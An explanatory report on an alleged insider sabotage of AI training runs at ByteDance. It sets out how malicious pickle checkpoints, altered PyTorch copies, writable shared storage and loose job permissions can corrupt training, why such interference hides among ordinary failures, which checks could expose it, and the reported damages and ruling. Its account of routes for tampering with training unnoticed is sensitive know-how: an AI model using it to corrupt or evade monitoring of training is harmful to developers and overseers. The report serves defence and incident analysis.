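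A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild a saved object, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. Programmers can save almost any Python object this way, such as configuration values or the full state of an optimiser, without designing a file layout for it. But an instruction can also make Python import a function and call it. The file can only name a function, not contain one, but this limit gives little protection because some of Python's built-in functions will run any text they receive as code. Hugging Face demonstrates the problem with a harmless file that prints a message when someone opens it and then returns its original data.

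Suppose a researcher starts a run on 64 GPUs from a checkpoint in which a colleague has hidden code. In many training programs, every process loads the checkpoint separately, so the code would run 64 times across eight machines. It could read or change anything the researcher can, and the system would record its actions under her name. Separate user accounts do not prevent this, because the victim opens the file herself.

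### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's loading function has an option called `weights_only`. When it is on, PyTorch replaces Python's pickle reader with a stricter one, which allows only the functions and classes needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and a few other simple types. If the file refers to any other function or class, loading stops with an error.

The option has existed since 2022, but it was off by default for more than two years. In November 2024, *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, announced that the option would be on by default from version 2.6. The notice cited the ByteDance case as an example of an attack through checkpoints, though ByteDance has never confirmed that method. PyTorch had been warning users about the change since version 2.4, released in July 2024, so the case did not prompt it. Version 2.6 came out on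 29 January 2025, and PyTorch (2025) described the new default as an important security improvement that would break compatibility with older code.

The restricted mode has had two serious flaws. One let a malicious file run commands even with the option on in version 2.5.1 and earlier, according to *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025), an entry in the United States government's National Vulnerability Database. GitHub rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Version 2.6 fixed it before the database published the entry in April 2025, but anyone who had switched the option on in an older version had less protection than they thought.

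The other flaw affected every version before 2.10, including those in which the restricted mode was already the default. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026). OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, traces this to missing checks on the file's instructions and the stated size of its data. Any such code would have the victim's permissions because it would run inside her process.

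| PyTorch version | Ordinary loading | Published flaws in the restricted mode |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 and earlier | Unrestricted unless the programmer chose otherwise | Those of April 2025 and January 2026 |
| 2.6 up to, but not including, 2.10 | Restricted by default | That of January 2026 |
| 2.10 | Restricted by default | Neither of these two |

The mode is still well worth having, because an attacker who could otherwise use a documented feature of pickle must instead find a bug that is still unfixed in the victim's version of PyTorch. But installing the fix can be awkward for a research team, because a new version may slightly change a run's results, and researchers don't want that to happen halfway through a month of comparisons.

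PyTorch warns that the mode is also not designed to stop denial-of-service attacks, so a file that makes a job crash or run out of memory may still get through.

The main drawback for researchers is that some legitimate files no longer load. *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious model files, cites an earlier finding that PyTorch's restricted mode blocks 15% of files on Hugging Face. When a file is blocked, PyTorch's error message lists two options. The user can approve the particular functions the file needs or switch the restriction off. Switching it off is the recommended option in PyTorch's manual for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object.

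In both cases, PyTorch says users should do this only if they trust the source. *SECURITY.md*, a copy of PyTorch's security policy kept by the Linux distribution Debian, tells users never to load an untrusted checkpoint with the restriction off. This is good advice for files from strangers, but it doesn't help much against an insider, because a researcher would trust a checkpoint from a close colleague.

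To rely less on each user's judgement, a company can use a PyTorch setting that forces the restricted mode on throughout a program, even where the code asks for unrestricted loading. Administrators could switch this setting on for every job on a cluster. A determined user might still turn the restriction off, but just running an old script would no longer do so. Someone would then have to convert the blocked files or approve the functions they need, which could take days for a team with years of checkpoints.

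Scanning is less disruptive. Hugging Face lists the functions that each uploaded pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones, but warns that the check is not foolproof. *Fickling*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, blocks any import not on an approved list (*Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). Hugging Face also lets people sign their uploads. A signature confirms who uploaded a file, not that the file is safe, but inside a company it would make planting code riskier for an insider.

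### Safetensors

A more thorough solution is a file format that contains no instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes one that the company developed, called safetensors. Each file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A program that loads the file reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and never needs to call a function named in the file.

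The format is now the default for distributing models on Hugging Face. In April 2026 it moved to the PyTorch Foundation, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team to build it into PyTorch. Debian's copy of PyTorch's security policy ranks it as the safest choice but also the most limited in what it supports.

That restriction matters more for training than for publishing a finished model. Almost all of a training checkpoint consists of arrays, which safetensors can hold, but the step number, the optimiser's settings and other small items may not fit naturally. A team then has to save them separately in a plain text format and write code to reassemble the checkpoint. This takes perhaps a few days for a stable project, but a team whose project changes every week has to keep updating that code.

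Old files are another problem, because somebody has to open a pickle file to convert it. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reviewed the safetensors library for EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, and found that the tool for converting PyTorch files could itself run arbitrary code. A cautious team would convert its old checkpoints in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and access only to the file being converted.

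Safetensors also doesn't check whether a checkpoint's parameters are correct. An insider with permission to overwrite a checkpoint could change them, and the file would load normally. According to the 2023 review, the library did not check for exceptional values, which usually means infinities and "not a number" values. Even that check would miss incorrect parameters that were ordinary numbers. PyTorch's own format includes a checksum for each part of the file, but the checksums are meant to catch accidental damage, and saving an altered file creates new, matching ones.

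Detecting a deliberate change requires a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one byte does. The person who saves the checkpoint has to record the hash where colleagues can't edit it, and anyone loading the checkpoint later has to check the file against that hash first.

### Libraries and software environments

A change to a shared copy of PyTorch or a shared container image affects every job that starts from it, without altering the researchers' own code.

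Containers are the usual way to keep users' software apart. A container is a group of ordinary processes that have their own view of the machine's files, running processes and often its network. Linux calls each of these views a namespace. Two researchers can therefore use different versions of PyTorch on the same machine without seeing each other's processes. Their containers still share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape its container. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it runs its own kernel, but it is usually harder to set up with GPUs and fast networking.

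The more common weakness on a training cluster is that administrators deliberately connect the shared disks to every container, because jobs need the data on them. If the team also keeps its libraries on those disks, the containers don't protect the libraries.

A company can protect an environment by signing it and making it read-only. A researcher submits a list of the libraries she needs, with exact versions. A build system assembles the image, computes its hash and signs the hash with a key that ordinary users do not have. The cluster checks the signature before a job starts, and the job can read the environment but not change it. An insider who wants to alter PyTorch for everyone has to get the change through the build system, where a second person can review it.

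The signature shows only that the image came from the build system, so review adds very little security if the reviewer approves everything. A read-only environment also doesn't protect a job from other things it loads. Code from a malicious checkpoint could change how PyTorch behaves in that job's memory without changing the files on disk.

Signed environments would give researchers less flexibility. Someone debugging a program might add a line to PyTorch to print a value, then delete it minutes later. In a signed environment, she would have to rebuild the image for each change. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers modify a private copy for short experiments, but require the signed version for long runs and for any model that colleagues will reuse.

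The habit of editing libraries also makes sabotage easier to explain away. According to his former colleagues, Tian explained the altered PyTorch code by saying that he had wanted to study it. That would have been believable on a cluster where people often edited PyTorch. If the environments had been read-only, he might not have been able to make the edit, and it would have stood out if he had.

### Storage that everyone can write to

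Shared disks hold datasets, processed data, scripts, configuration files and checkpoints. Linux gives each file an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. Research teams often give the whole group write permission so that members can correct a label while the file's owner is on holiday, or keep access to an intern's data after the internship ends.

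Anyone in the group can then overwrite a file that other people's jobs will read. It is also easy to leave a file exposed by accident, because on Linux, permission to delete or replace a file normally depends on the folder it is in. If a researcher marks her dataset as read-only but keeps it in a folder where everyone can write, a colleague can still delete it and put another file with the same name in its place.

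The image project in the former colleagues' account kept its processed text features on a server that the group shared. According to Z Finance, the colleagues say that the project's runs began to go wrong in mid-March 2024. If someone had altered the features, each later run that read them would have trained on the wrong information, even if the researcher's code and the copy of PyTorch were sound. This could have happened if others in the group could write to the folder that held the features, but the colleagues' account does not establish who had permission to do so.

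The obvious control is to separate reading from writing. One person or automated process writes each version of a dataset, and everyone else can only read it. Nobody edits a version once it is written, so the owner makes corrections by publishing a new one. Keeping three full copies of a 200-terabyte dataset would take 600 terabytes, but storage systems can store just the differences between versions, which takes far less space when the corrections are small. People still have to wait for the owner to make corrections they could have made themselves in a minute.

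Separating read access from write access makes sabotage easier to guard against than theft, at least in this respect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, mainly concerns the theft of a model's parameters. It recommends that developers keep the parameters on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access to them and set up a programme to deal with insider threats. A thief only needs to read the file, so preventing theft means stopping many researchers from opening it. Someone who wants to corrupt the file has to write to it, and a team can restrict write access without hiding the file from anyone.

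### Rights over other people's jobs and machines

Linux normally lets users stop only their own processes, while an administrator can stop anyone's. This protection disappears if the whole team shares one account, because the system then treats everyone's processes as belonging to the same user. It is also weak if everyone has administrator rights, which researchers often want so they can install software more easily.

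Per-user identities restore the barrier. Each person logs in with her own account, and every job she submits runs under that account on every machine. Separate accounts also make it possible to tell afterwards who did what. Containers can undermine this because many run their programs as an administrator by default. Unless the cluster maps that administrator to an ordinary account outside the container, the program may be able to change other people's files on any shared disk connected to the container.

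The scheduler has its own permissions, separate from the operating system's. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, divides a cluster into namespaces, which are different from Linux namespaces. An administrator can let someone start and delete jobs in one namespace and give her no rights in another. If a team shares a namespace, a member who may delete jobs can usually delete a teammate's. Giving each person a separate namespace prevents this but creates more quotas and permissions to manage.

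Kubernetes namespaces separate names and permissions, but they do not block network traffic by themselves. A training run's processes constantly exchange messages, and PyTorch's standard tools for this neither encrypt the messages nor check who sent them, because both would slow training down. PyTorch's developers intend these tools only for trusted networks. A cluster with several teams therefore needs network rules that keep one team's jobs from connecting to another's. Operators of TorchServe, PyTorch's software for running finished models for users, are also responsible for keeping separate models from interacting or reading each other's data, according to its documentation.

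Direct logins can bypass the scheduler's permissions. An administrator can configure Slurm, a scheduler common in research computing, to refuse a login unless the user has a job running on that machine. But if two people's jobs share the machine, both can still log in. To prevent that, the administrator can give each job whole machines, but a job that needs only two of a machine's eight GPUs would then leave the other six idle.

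Taking away rights over colleagues' jobs also has a drawback. If a run hangs while its owner is asleep, teammates can't cancel it to free the GPUs for other work. A team could leave this to an on-call engineer, or let teammates cancel jobs only through a tool that records their name and immediately notifies the owner. Someone could still use the tool maliciously, but the job's owner would find out.

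### Was isolation weak at ByteDance?

TechNode wrote in October 2024 that the incident revealed security management problems in ByteDance's training processes. That may well be right, but ByteDance has published nothing about how it configured the cluster, including who could log in to which machines, who could write to the shared disks, and whether users had separate accounts. "Weak isolation" is therefore an inference from what Tian did or allegedly did, and some versions of events support it more strongly than others.

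Tian's account of the GPT-written program, as 凤凰网科技 relays it, implies that he could interfere with a teammate's job. If he only stopped the other intern's program, he may have used a permission the team gave its members so they could clear stuck jobs. In that case the cluster worked as intended and he abused the team's trust. It is harder to explain this way why the program hung, because cancelling a job through a scheduler ends it rather than freezing it. He probably had some access to the program's processes, its files or the machine it ran on. He might also have caused the hang indirectly, for example by overloading something that both jobs used.

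Z Finance reports that he also alleged in the podcast that the other intern had stopped teammates' training jobs. No independent evidence supports this. If it is true, at least two interns could stop other people's jobs, which would suggest that the whole team had such rights. But the scheduler may have stopped those jobs to make room for the other intern's project because it had higher priority.

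The former colleagues' signed statement about altered PyTorch code on one machine is clearer evidence of a weakness, though perhaps only on that machine. If the statement is accurate, Tian could change a library that a colleague's jobs relied on. The colleagues also cite the machine's login records, which can distinguish two people only if they log in under separate identities or from places that the company can tell apart. This suggests that ByteDance had at least one sensible control. Users may have had separate accounts but the same permissions once they logged in.

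The anonymous GitHub text from October 2024 goes further and alleges that Tian changed the cluster's PyTorch code. If that means a central copy used by many jobs, ByteDance had let an intern edit software that a large group depended on, which would be a serious failure. An altered copy on one machine would be much less surprising, and the same could happen to many research teams.

The Hugging Face rumour implies the least about ByteDance's cluster, because if Tian did use this route, the main weakness was in how the whole field exchanged models. Someone who plants code in a shared model needs only permission to share models. In June and July 2024, PyTorch still loaded pickle files without restriction by default. A team that had switched on the restricted mode would still have been vulnerable to the flaw that NVD published in April 2025, provided the attacker knew about it.

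ByteDance's own accusation, that he wrote and tampered with code, fits any of these routes.

The intern's position may have mattered as much as the cluster's design. He had been an intern at ByteDance since 2021, according to the article carried by 凤凰网科技 in July 2026, and he called himself the most senior intern in his group. People who stay on a team for three years tend to collect permissions from old projects, which administrators often forget to remove, so he may have been able to do things a new intern could not.

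All of these accounts make it likely that isolation between members of the same team was loose, whether by accident or by choice. They provide little evidence about isolation between teams. ByteDance says the interference affected one research project and did not reach its commercial projects or large models, which could mean that the barriers around the team held or that Tian never tried to cross them.

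## Why is quiet sabotage of a training run slow to detect?

Shine reports that ByteDance's notice dated Tian's interference to June and July 2024 and his dismissal to August. At most about three months passed between the first act and the dismissal. ByteDance questioned him before dismissing him, so the detection lag (the time until someone recognised the interference as deliberate) was shorter. The company has not published the date it first suspected sabotage.

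The former colleagues say they found altered PyTorch code on 30 July and apparent disruption tools the next day. If the interference began in June, as ByteDance says, the lag before detection was two months at most. If it began in mid-March, when the colleagues say their runs first went wrong, the lag was about four and a half months. If the roughly ten days in Tian's account fell in June or July, the lag could have been anything from a few days to two months.

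### Ordinary failures

Training runs fail so often that one more failure attracts little attention. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training a language model on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or almost eight a day. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated tools handled nearly all of them, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

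*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 778,135 language-model training jobs on the company's own platform over three months. It lists about 55,000 incidents, including 5,506 jobs that hung (roughly 60 a day) and 9,582 manual restarts by engineers to change code or data. Tian's team worked on images a year earlier, so its rates may have been quite different.

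A crash with an error message is usually quick to trace. Wan and colleagues report that it takes about a minute to detect one and two to fifteen minutes to locate the cause. A hung job prints nothing, and they describe one that took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. The same symptom can also have different causes. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, engineers traced 21 hangs to infrastructure and five to mistakes in researchers' code.

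These failures hide a saboteur much better in a large run than in a small one. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the paper on an openly documented language model, reports hardware problems almost every week on a 480-GPU run. If faults rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, that rate and Meta's both imply one hardware interruption every month or two on 64 GPUs. Tian says he intervened manually about five times in ten days, which would be far too many stops for hardware to explain on 64 GPUs. But Wan and colleagues show a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in ten days, some of them after deliberate restarts, and five more stops there might not have drawn attention.

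Small runs also stop because of their own software. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source language models, attributes 34.6% of crashes to missing or incompatible software. When a model ran but gave wrong results, problems with the environment or configuration were again the most likely cause. A researcher who finds something odd in her copy of PyTorch therefore has good reason to blame a bad installation.

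A slow job is not suspicious by itself, because ordinary engineering problems can also slow training. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, cites a project whose training speed fell by 22% when engineers increased the number of machines from 16 to 60. In the same project, correcting a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster.

The tools that keep large runs going can make sabotage harder to notice, because they are designed to get the run moving again. ByteDance's system removes suspect machines, restarts the job or returns to earlier code, often without establishing exactly what went wrong. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, retrying alone resolved 22.7% of failures. The system treats these as temporary faults, such as a dropped network connection. If someone had killed a process, a restart would have fixed that too, and nobody would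 have had a reason to investigate.

### Errors that leave no trace

Training runs can also be corrupted by accident. GPUs sometimes return the wrong answer to a calculation without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Their research on it is the best available evidence of how much corruption a training run can undergo before anyone notices.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy machines. The researchers trained identical models on both, using software that made all the healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference came from the faults. During initial training, the loss on the faulty machines stayed close to the loss on the healthy ones, while the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy machines. When the researchers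 trained existing models further on some of the faulty machines, the loss spiked, and in a few cases the errors ruined the model.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately caused errors by flipping bits in a GPU's multiplications while it trained small language models. Ten clean runs of the smallest model ended with an average loss of 4.30 and a spread of 0.006. Errors in one step out of ten raised the loss to 4.77, and errors in one step out of a hundred raised it to 4.33. With errors in one step out of a thousand, the loss was 4.30, the same as the clean average. Some faults also caused small spikes in the loss, which looked the same as spikes in healthy runs.

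In a 10,000-step experiment, researchers introduced a fault about once every hundred steps and let it last for one to five steps. The final loss was only about 3% higher than in clean runs, but the clean runs had reached that loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so the faults had wasted at least 30% of the training. The difference was much larger than the variation between clean runs. A team with several trusted runs for comparison would have noticed it immediately, but without those runs, the loss curve would have looked normal and the model would have seemed only slightly worse than expected.

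A 3% rise would not set off ByteDance's loss alarm. Wan and colleagues give a fivefold increase in the loss or the gradient as an example of what their system treats as a fault. The gradient alarm might have caught some of the faults in the experiment, because many errors of that type make the gradient jump. It would be much less useful against the altered random seeds alleged in the anonymous GitHub text, because these change which examples the model is trained on but would leave each gradient looking ordinary.

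A machine can pass a hardware test and still be faulty. The Nvidia diagnostic tool that ByteDance uses catches only 70% of silent data corruption, according to Wan and colleagues, who needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind one error. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) warned that such errors can take months to debug, and Meta (2025) added that a device may begin to fail only after months of use. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that published incident counts are probably too low because the most damaging corruption goes uncounted.

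Engineers who met an unexplained fault in June 2024 could therefore reasonably still have suspected the hardware in July. If ByteDance's AML engineers failed to find a cause, as TechNode reports, citing Jiemian, that alone would not show incompetence. A competent team looking for the wrong kind of cause could take two months, or even four, to discover the sabotage.

### How many runs it takes to see a drop

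Suppose a researcher suspects that something is lowering her models' scores. She can train several models in the suspect environment and several in a clean one, then compare the averages. The number of runs she needs in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of honest runs (a measure of how far they typically fall from their average) and δ is the drop she wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of that size. Halving the drop quadruples the number of runs.

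The inputs below are illustrative. Each run uses 64 GPUs for five days, and she does the runs one after another.

| Size of the drop | Runs in each group | GPU-hours for both groups | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice σ | 4 | 61,440 | 40 days |
| Equal to σ | 16 | 245,760 | 160 days |
| Half of σ | 63 | 967,680 | 630 days |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed for very small groups, so in the first row she would want five or six. Even the largest of these drops takes more than a month to test properly, and few managers would approve tests for the other two on a hunch.

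Testing on smaller models takes much less compute. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, errors in one step out of a hundred raised the loss by 0.03, with a spread of 0.006 between clean runs and 0.018 between faulty ones. If those spreads are standard deviations, three or four runs in each group would be enough to detect the difference, and each run took only 1,000 steps on one GPU. However, the test works only if the sabotage affects the small model in the same way, so it would miss a change that acts only in jobs on many GPUs.

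The comparison also requires a clean group. If both groups load the same altered library, their scores fall together and the test shows no difference. After a few weeks, the team may take the lower scores as normal.

### Why one clue is not enough

Even after an investigator finds something strange, an innocent cause may still be much more likely than sabotage. Suppose, again for illustration, that one unexplained failure in 1,000 is deliberate, and that a clue such as an unexpected edit to a library turns up in every deliberate case and in 2% of innocent ones. Among 1,000 failures, the clue would appear in the one deliberate case and in about 20 innocent ones, so an accusation based on it alone would be right about 1 time in 21, or 5% of the time.

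A second clue of the same strength raises the probability of sabotage to about 71%. Investigators multiply the starting odds by the strength of each clue, which gives (1/999) × 50 × 50 ≈ 2.5, or odds of five to two in favour of sabotage. If only one failure in 10,000 is deliberate, the same two clues raise the probability to just 20%.

The former colleagues describe something similar happening at the end of July. Tian had an innocent explanation for the altered PyTorch code, and the files in his directory the next day made it harder to believe. But the calculation works only if the clues are independent. A researcher honestly studying how training jobs fail might both edit PyTorch and keep programs that make jobs fail, so finding the programs would add less than a factor of 50. The login records narrowed down who could have made the edit but didn't show why it was made.

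### What would shorten the lag

Several checks could have exposed the interference sooner, but which would have worked depends on what Tian did. The methods below range from the one he admits using to one that is only an unverified rumour.

| Check | Stopped or frozen program (Tian's admission) | Altered PyTorch (signed and anonymous allegations) | Altered model parameters (anonymous allegation) | Code hidden in a shared model (rumour) |
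|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun from a clean snapshot | Run works again, which looks like a passing fault | Results recover, which points to the environment | Results recover if the snapshot is older than the change | Fault returns if the rerun loads the same model |
| Hashes of code, environment and checkpoints | Nothing | Caught when the next job starts | Caught if the owner recorded the original hash | Caught only if someone changed the file after hashing |
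| Reference run | Nothing, unless he also stops that run | Caught if the run uses the altered copy for long enough | Nothing, unless it tests that checkpoint | Caught only if it loads that model |
| Logs tied to a person | Who stopped the job | Who changed the file | Who overwrote the checkpoint | Who uploaded the model |
| Comparison across users | One person's jobs stop unusually often | Bad results share a machine or a library copy | Bad results share a checkpoint | Bad results share a model |

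Rerunning is usually the first thing to try. When engineers suspect a hardware error, they usually go back to a checkpoint, repeat the calculation and see whether the problem returns (Lockwood, *Silent data corruption*). Altenbernd and colleagues automated a version of this that recomputes only the latest step. It brought their models back to the loss of clean runs, and the monitoring slowed training by about 1%. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines recomputation with other protections, with an overhead of 1.65% to 6.76% of running time on two small models.

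These methods work because a random hardware error is unlikely to happen the same way twice. Altered code gives the same wrong answer each time, so recomputing a step would appear to confirm the original result. A useful rerun has to start from copies of the libraries, data and parameters from before the trouble began. If the run then recovers, the researcher can put the newer parts back one at a time until the fault returns.

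ByteDance's later system does part of this by returning a job to an earlier version of the researchers' code, which resolved 6.9% of incidents in one large job and 11.2% in another. But it changes the code in place and leaves the rest of each machine's software as it was, which in tests made restarts about 11 times faster than rebuilding everything. An altered copy of PyTorch would probably remain after such a restart, whereas a full rebuild might replace it with a clean one.

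The most direct defence against altered PyTorch would be to check the environment's hash at the start of every job, which would catch a change when the next job started. The check would have to cover the containers, where *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* alleges that Tian made his changes.

A check that blocked jobs whenever a library's hash changed would raise constant false alarms on a team whose members often edit libraries. If the team had instead recorded the hashes for each run without blocking any jobs, the colleagues who found the altered code on 30 July could have listed every run that had used it. That list might also have resolved much of the dispute over whether the interference began in March or June.

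A reference run is a short training job whose correct result engineers already know. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study trains a small language model on each machine and compares the output with stored values. ByteDance has each machine load fixed parameters and run one training step on a fixed input, then checks that all the outputs match bit for bit. A nightly reference run would limit the delay in detection to about a day for any fault it could detect.

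Engineers designed these tests to find bad hardware, so adapting them to detect sabotage takes care. A test that uses its own clean copy of PyTorch would pass on a machine where someone had altered the installed copy. A test that runs only one training step would miss a change that acts only occasionally. Small changes can also fall within the range that a team accepts as normal. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), for example, counts models that Meta trained on AMD and Nvidia GPUs as equivalent when their training losses differ by no more than 0.3%.

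None of this would expose someone who only stops other people's jobs, because he doesn't have to change any file those jobs load. If Tian's account is complete, logs would have been the quickest way to identify him. A record linking every stopped process to a user account could have revealed his first intervention on the day it happened, if someone had looked. Wan and colleagues write that ByteDance's system saves code changes in a database so that engineers can trace them. A direct edit on a machine would bypass that database, and only the machine's own records of logins and file changes could show who made it.

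A company also has to keep its logs for longer than sabotage takes to detect. If it deleted them after 60 days, investigators starting on 30 July would have no logs from before the end of May. This might be why ByteDance's notice starts in June, and why the anonymous GitHub text, in ChinaTalk's translation, described the two months it reported as "currently traceable", but ByteDance has not said how long it kept the relevant logs.

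Comparing failures across users can reveal a pattern that no individual researcher would see. If ten people use the cluster equally and 20 of their jobs stop without explanation in a month, each person would expect about two. If the failures were random, the chance that any one of them would have ten or more would be below 1 in 10,000. A researcher with that many might still have a bug in her code, so her colleagues would next check whether her jobs also stop in a clean environment.

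Comparing machines, libraries and checkpoints can help engineers trace corrupted results. ByteDance's engineers do something similar to find faulty hardware. They divide the machines into groups and rerun the job on each group, then divide them differently and rerun it. The machine that is in the failing group both times is probably the faulty one. This method could have led them to a machine with an altered copy of PyTorch, provided the reruns used the software installed on it. But if they had then removed the machine as faulty hardware without examining its software, the symptoms would have stopped and they would have missed the sabotage.

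Investigators also have to keep these comparisons from the saboteur. If Tian did learn from the daily fault meetings, as the anonymous GitHub text alleges, his colleagues' attempts to find the fault helped him avoid detection.

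## How large was the damage, and what did the court order?

ByteDance has never published an estimate of the damage. Reports on the case give figures for a rumoured loss, the company's claim in court, the payment the court ordered, and the wages Tian forfeited. The rumoured loss is about 145 times the ordered payment, partly because the two figures measure different things.

The anonymous WeChat message of October 2024 did not explain its figures of more than 8,000 GPUs and over ten million US dollars. In the Chinese wording that 凤凰网科技 quotes, ByteDance called both the GPU figure and a loss of "over ten million dollars" seriously exaggerated. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, and Shine both reported in English that ByteDance had denied a loss of tens of millions, although Quinn gave the rumoured figure as $10 million. A loss of $12 million would be consistent with the denial in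 the English reports but not with the Chinese one.

In court, ByteDance asked for far less than the rumoured amount. It sought 8 million yuan for losses, 20,000 yuan (about $2,760) for reasonable expenses, and a public apology, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*. Chinese companies often sue employees, but suing an intern for so much is unusual, according to *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), a Reuters report in The Star.

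The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, or 6.25% of the main claim, according to the ruling that Bloomberg reviewed. That is about $69,000 at Xu's exchange rate. The table converts the sums into GPU time at $2 per hour, an assumed price for renting a high-end GPU in 2024.

| Sum | Amount | What it measures | Computing it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumoured loss | Over $10 million | Unknown; the message gave no method | 8,000 GPUs for 26 days |
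| ByteDance's claim | 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses | What the company asked the court to award | 256 GPUs for 90 days |
| Ordered payment | 500,000 yuan ($69,000) | Compensation for breach of contract | 256 GPUs for less than six days |
| Forfeited wages | Not published | What ByteDance had paid Tian, not what it lost | Not applicable |

### How much computing could have been lost?

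The former colleagues' statement allows a rough check on these sums. They say that Tian's text-to-image project involved a thousand GPUs or more, according to 凤凰网科技, and that the video project, Goku, at first had about as many. If Goku had 1,000 GPUs from May to July 2024, when they say the damage to it was worst, it could have used about 2.2 million GPU-hours, worth $4.4 million at the assumed price.

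ByteDance's claim equals a quarter of that. If the interference lasted only through June and July, as ByteDance says, the claim equals about 38% of what 1,000 GPUs could have done in that time. Either share is believable if the colleagues' description is accurate. According to 字母榜, they said Goku's training at first stopped every day or two, later could hardly run for two or three hours at a stretch, and finally had so many loss spikes that no meaningful experiment was possible.

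The rumoured $10 million is much harder to reach. It equals 5 million GPU-hours, more than twice what 1,000 GPUs could have supplied in those three months. Goku would have needed about 2,260 GPUs on average, with none of them producing anything useful. Its share grew from June, so this isn't impossible, but the estimate supports ByteDance's view that the rumour was exaggerated.

The earlier image project, LlamaGen, adds little to the total. The colleagues say it used at most 100 GPUs and recovered when its lead author downloaded a fresh copy of the language model that processed its text. Even losing a month on 100 GPUs would waste only 72,000 GPU-hours, or $144,000.

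Tian's account of about five interventions implies a much smaller loss than the $1.1 million ByteDance claimed. To reach that sum, each intervention would have had to waste about 110,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,000 GPUs sitting idle for more than four and a half days. A team would have noticed that much sooner. So either ByteDance accused him in court of much more than five stoppages, or computing made up only part of its claim. The company has not published a breakdown.

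### Costs that GPU-hours leave out

The rental price of the lost computing time may differ from what ByteDance actually lost. If the company owned the GPUs and would otherwise have left some of them idle, the extra cost was mainly electricity. If it had to rent more GPUs to catch up, it paid the full rental price. According to the colleagues, Goku had priority for newly rented GPUs, so the rental price is a reasonable guide for that project.

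Staff time may have cost more than the court awarded. According to the colleagues' account in 字母榜, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock for the worst month or two, and met every morning and evening to hand over. Keeping one person on duty at all times for 60 days takes 1,440 hours, which at an assumed $50 an hour would cost $72,000, slightly more than the 500,000 yuan award. The meetings and debugging would add to that. 凤凰网科技 describes the debugging as rereading logs, repeating jobs and trying to reproduce faults on other machines. Even when training recovered after a change, the team often could not tell whether it had solved the problem.

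The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. ByteDance started Goku two months after OpenAI presented its video model Sora, when several companies were trying to catch up. Losing a few months could have mattered a great deal commercially, or hardly at all if the project was going to be late anyway.

The damage from misled research is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done with correct results. Wrongly dropping a good method might set research back by months, but if the researcher would have dropped it anyway, only the run is lost. 字母榜 reports that Tian told the podcast he had affected the experiments of the intern he targeted, but nobody else's research or papers. That is hard to reconcile with his colleagues' description of Goku as a project that many people worked on together from the start, although he does not say that the program he stopped belonged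 to Goku.

The colleagues have a motive to stress how much the interference harmed them, and they have not published job records that would let an outsider add up the lost hours. ByteDance presumably has such records and would have needed them to support its claim.

### What is known of the ruling

Almost everything public about the ruling comes from Bloomberg's article and Tian's podcast interview. IT之家, 凤凰网科技 and 聯合新聞網 all take their accounts of the ruling from Bloomberg, so they are not independent sources for what it says.

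None of these reports gives the date of the ruling. The Haidian court must have ruled between 25 November 2024, when it accepted the case, and 7 October 2026, when Bloomberg's article appeared. The Chinese technology site DoNews reports that Tian lost in court shortly before the NeurIPS award, which would mean the court ruled within about two weeks of accepting the case. The site probably confused the ruling with the start of the lawsuit. It also calls the payment a fine, but fines go to the state and this money would go to ByteDance.

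Reports disagree about whether Tian must forfeit all his wages on top of paying 500,000 yuan. The Chinese outlets citing Bloomberg say he must. But according to 字母榜, Tian said the 500,000 yuan equaled his three years of intern wages plus some of the company's legal costs. If so, the sum already includes the wages, and the fourth figure in the table mostly repeats the third.

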